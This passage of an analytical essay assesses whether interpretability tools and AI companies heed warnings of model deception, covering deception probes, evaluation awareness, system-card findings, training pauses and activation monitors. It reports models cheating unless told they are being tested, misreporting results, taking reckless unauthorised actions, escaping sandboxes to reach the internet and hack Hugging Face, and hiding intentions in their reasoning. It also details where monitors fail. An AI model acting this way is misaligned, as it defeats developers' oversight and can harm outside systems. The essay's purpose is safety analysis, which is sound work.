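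Role-play also complicates tests of deception detectors. One standard test casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding an underground facility, and the President asks whether the classified documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who had most likely written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A detector that doesn't flag such a reply may be working properly, since playing a role is not an attempt to deceive, but the test would count it as a miss.

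Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it was very hard to convince otherwise. A test that scored its answer as a lie would be mislabelling a sincere mistake. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found more evidence for a related worry, that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs their lies supposedly contradict.

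Detectors might still work on a real schemer, and Smith and his coauthors say that those trained on simple cases might generalise. But they argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they use its results to justify a costly step such as pausing deployment, especially if the model has done nothing visibly wrong. For now, the lack of such evidence supports Yudkowsky's use of "speculative" in his forecast, even where measured accuracy is high.

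The best available labels of deception come from a model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is hardly in doubt. But probes tested only on such cases may miss deception that a model never writes down. Smith and his coauthors warn that such deception may become possible as models do more of their thinking without writing it out, which would make probes more necessary and harder to check. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that these models were becoming harder to monitor.

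### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model. By 2026, these cards included findings from inside the models that nobody had planted there. The most recent findings concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

In November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether that awareness made the model behave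 better or worse, or by how much.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, in an environment that tempts it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. In other runs, Fable 5.2 described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. Nobody had asked for this deception, and comparing the model's statements with its code was enough to find it.

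In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analysis indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, the same month, the company reported that the model's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though it had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

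By April 2026, Anthropic had examined Claude Mythos Preview with a sparse autoencoder. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the model's card, the autoencoder's features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the same notes describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and monitored them using features for deception, test awareness and similar concepts.

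In Anthropic's basic audit of Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, the model mentioned being in a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts, All Things How reported. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, its deceptive behaviour rose, and by more than in earlier models. This is stronger evidence than a feature's label because changing the internal state changed the behaviour. The rise is still hard to interpret exactly, since suppressing one representation may disturb others.

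These findings are firmer than Yudkowsky led his readers to expect. Reporting that a model treats a situation as a test, and showing that it deceives more when that awareness is suppressed, goes well beyond saying that some tensors "might possibly" be planning something. But the warning in his story comes before the system has done anything. With Mythos 5, the reckless actions were already visible, and the internal evidence helped to explain them. With Opus 4.7, the intervention showed that ordinary tests may have made the model look more honest than it was. In neither case did researchers detect a plan to deceive the operators before there was any other sign of it.

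Evaluation awareness also limits what the internal evidence can establish. Even a perfect detector may find no deceptive intent during a test because the model has none while it thinks it is being watched. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Adapting the tools to each new model

The engineers Yudkowsky describes have a system so new that their methods may not work on it. He was right that a detector built for one model does not automatically work on another. A probe's weights correspond to particular positions in one model's activations, and another model may have a different number of activations, arranged differently. A sparse autoencoder has to be retrained for the new model and its features relabeled. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares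 add that each generation of models is usually much more complex than the last, so they find it hard to see interpretability catching up at its current pace.

Retraining probes, though, has turned out to be fairly routine. Von Klinski and colleagues applied the same recipes to Llama and two of Google's Gemma models. *Rift* (2026) moved a deception probe between model families without retraining it. It described each activation by its similarity to the model's activations for 48 shared reference points, which gives 48 comparable numbers for any model. A probe built on Qwen could then detect deception in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Anthropic trained its autoencoder for Mythos Preview on a snapshot from the later stages of training, so the tool was ready in time for the card. The worst version of Yudkowsky's scene, in which a slightly different tensor format defeats the attempt, doesn't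 describe a well-prepared laboratory in 2026.

Knowing whether the adapted tool still works is harder. *Did you lie?* cites earlier work in which probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Von Klinski and colleagues ran three tests for known confusions on Gemma 4, and the probe based on the question "Did you lie?" separated true from false almost perfectly in all of them. But it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. An engineer who had run only the first three tests would have trusted it. With a new kind of model, such as one that did not reason in words, engineers would also lose the labels that make such checks possible.

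### Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan that developers would run on a model before and after treating it through training. He said he would bet strongly that a reliable scan for even very advanced AI would exist within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, which by his estimates might be years before the scan.

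Nanda replied the following month that he had once believed interpretability was the realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe, and no longer did. Some people favour interpretability because a deceptive AI can fake its outputs, while faking its thoughts looks harder. He argued that they hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than their own tools, which also miss things and can't be checked against known correct answers. Proving that a model contains no deception is especially hard, because nobody can say whether an auditor would need to understand 90% of it or 99.99%. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned. His argument is mostly about whether finding no problems can reassure anyone, so it still allows for the kind of warning that Yudkowsky described.

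Amodei and Nanda also had different standards in mind. Nanda suggested that, for superintelligent systems, high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A tool that found nine out of ten faults in a model might meet Amodei's goal for 2027 but fall far short of that standard. However, probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and Nanda pointed out that an alarm can trigger a check that uses more. Judging by the arithmetic of two detectors, even a mediocre detector is valuable if its mistakes differ from those of the others.

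Nanda has since become more definite: on a later podcast page, Wiblin summarises Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead", because he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Amodei's deadline has not passed, but Anthropic had not reached his goal by late 2026. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

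## What AI companies did when warned, 2025 and 2026

In Yudkowsky's story, management asks what to do about the warning, and the engineer who found it has no fix. By 2025, companies had fixes for some kinds of deception, if tests could detect them.

### Remedies for measurable deception

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert behaviour, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deceiving people before acting. Across 26 evaluations, o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. For o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

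Behavioural tests provided both the warning and the evidence that the remedy worked. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert behaviour rarer. For example, a hypothetical model might recognise nine tests out of ten and never act covertly in those, but act covertly in 4% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.4%, while its rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test to it, would be 4%.

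In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents worked on ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents repeatedly proposed and tested training methods, and they reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the "safety gap", compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 humans had at most eight hours to develop their methods and might have done better with more time. But giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

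The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This gives some support to Paul Christiano's 2022 expectation that AI would become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

Both results are a long way from repairing a capable model that plans to deceive its developers. The agents could improve their methods because a benchmark scored each attempt. A model with a hidden plan may score well while keeping the plan, and the developers would then be choosing the methods that best hide the problem. The title of Anthropic's study limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which excludes hidden plans.

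Some researchers think developers can solve alignment in small steps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, since no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agrees that safeguards can improve along with the models. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Yudkowsky's claim about remedies was always mainly about what happens once they are.

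OpenAI had to take something very like Olah's mulligan in September 2026. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI decided not to restart that training run. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on a Beijing news site, it planned a new run with more training aimed at alignment, although the reward system already penalised escapes of this kind. It is hard to know in advance whether the extra training will be enough, since the penalty had not prevented this escape.

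### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Yudkowsky next claimed that management would carry on with the project. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work over safety several times.

| When | What prompted it | What the company held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026, Anthropic | Incidents: models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks, and some evaluations | Most training had resumed by 1 September |
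| August 2026, OpenAI | An incident, and tests of the new Astra model's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | It launched Astra by 11 September |
| 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI | Incident: the agent that reached the chatbot | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | It resumed training without live internet access |
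| September 2026, OpenAI | Behavioural tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November 2026 to January 2027, Anthropic | No incident | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research continued |

(Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards it for completing tasks.)

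In these decisions, both companies were reacting to things their models had already done, not to a plan that a researcher had found by reading a model's internals. The August pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's pause followed three incidents with its own models. In some of them, a faulty test setup had given the models internet access.

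But evidence from inside a model now has a role in stopping work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with classifiers reading a model's activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

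Management's first reason in the April passage was that nobody could be certain the bad intention was there. Under this rule, OpenAI now treats such uncertainty as grounds for pausing. However, the rule covers only a single training run or evaluation, so a company can follow it without considering whether to end the project. 千龙网 reported that during the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, after the agent had already got out.

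OpenAI had assumed this would not happen. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case assumed the model "could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tried to break the new defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October.

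GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to Yudkowsky's story because the warning was partly about deception. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore acted on a behavioural warning before release. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. That model may have been safer, or it may have been better at recognising the tests, and passing them would not show which.

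Withholding a release protects the public from a model, but the model still exists and the company's staff may still use it. In Yudkowsky's scenario that is no protection, because the danger comes from a system still in training. Pausing training reduces that danger while the pause lasts and gives engineers time to find a remedy. Only ending the project would contradict his forecast outright, and neither company has done so. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping", and OpenAI abandoned one training run but planned another.

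Yudkowsky was right about the outcome, but the managers he imagined were more complacent than the real ones. The pauses delayed research at both companies, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Both companies paused while reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

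The incidents were also a much better established warning than the one in the story, since a company really had been hacked, but the diagnosis was milder. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face breach, attributed the agents' behaviour to score-seeking (breaking rules to do well on their task) rather than a longer-term scheme. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had engaged in "motivated reasoning" by continuing to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet. Engineers can reasonably hope to correct faults like these by improving the training. Nobody yet knows how long a company would pause if it believed a model was plotting against it.

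### The rivals close behind

Management's second reason was that other projects were close behind, and Amodei gives almost the same reason in public. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his November essay in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Elsewhere in that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

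RogerDearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, used a numerical example to show when a company should stop building AI. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance by 20 points. But if stopping might persuade the others to stop too, and a general halt would raise the chance to 95%, the company should stop when it thinks the others are more than about 57% likely to follow. Every company that considers itself the most careful can do this calculation and decide to keep going, but they can't all be right about being the most careful.

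The companies have responded by calling for coordination. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult. The managers in Yudkowsky's warning used competition only as an excuse to do nothing, so it is a considerable improvement that real managers have also used it to argue for rules that would bind everyone. But until such rules exist, they are continuing development because of competition, as he described.

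The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much Amodei's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one pretraining run and continued the rest of its research.

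Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this wait to do more than the longer delay if the company keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, because it would apply every time a better model became available to speed up work on its successor. In that case, the wait would put off the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

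One commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice, suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and have plenty of later-stage training to do on them. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Even if the delay is sincere, Lifland's estimate means it adds very little time to find a remedy.

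Amodei rejects management's third reason, fatalism. He says that building AI is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", and that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, including being willing to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He continues because he is optimistic, so a warning would have to overcome that optimism to stop him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

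Many of the companies' staff are less optimistic than Amodei. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

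By late 2026, the worry was widespread among staff and managers at the AI companies. It had led to delays, new rules and a public campaign for legislation, but the companies were still building more powerful models.

### Whether the warning sign disappears

Yudkowsky's last claim was that the troublesome signal would soon vanish while the danger remained. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Yudkowsky described this effect in point 27 of his June list, but for activations rather than written reasoning.

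Developers know about the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie about their intentions in their reasoning. But developers can easily put pressure on the reasoning by accident, since a grader that rewards good answers may also have access to the reasoning behind them and reward that too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses reasoning that had come under such pressure, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this happened "quite a lot".

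A detector kept out of the reward can also lose its value, though more slowly. Suppose developers use an activation classifier only as an alarm, but change the training method whenever it goes off and keep whichever method stops the alarms. They are still selecting for models that don't set it off, even though they never train against it directly. To tell whether the behaviour has gone, they need another test that they haven't used to make these choices.

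The covert-behaviour results show how hard it is to judge from outside whether a model has been repaired. The fall from 13% to 0.4% would be expected if the remedy worked, but also, on Yudkowsky's claim, if the model had learned when to behave. Anthropic's tests on an unseen benchmark and on larger models are better evidence of a real repair, because a method that only suppressed the original symptoms would be less likely to pass them. They are weaker evidence if the model can recognise any benchmark as a test.

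So far, the warning signs in frontier models have not vanished. The September escape was plainly visible even though training had penalised such behaviour, and OpenAI found enough problems when testing GPT-6.1 Astra to stop its release. No company has publicly described finding a dangerous intention inside a frontier model, training away the sign of it, and later discovering that the intention remained. Such a case would be hard to discover, so it is important to know whether anyone would notice.

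In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version (METR, 2026). In October, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

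METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, the main reason for believing the risk was low in July weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic might not see the change in its own measurements.
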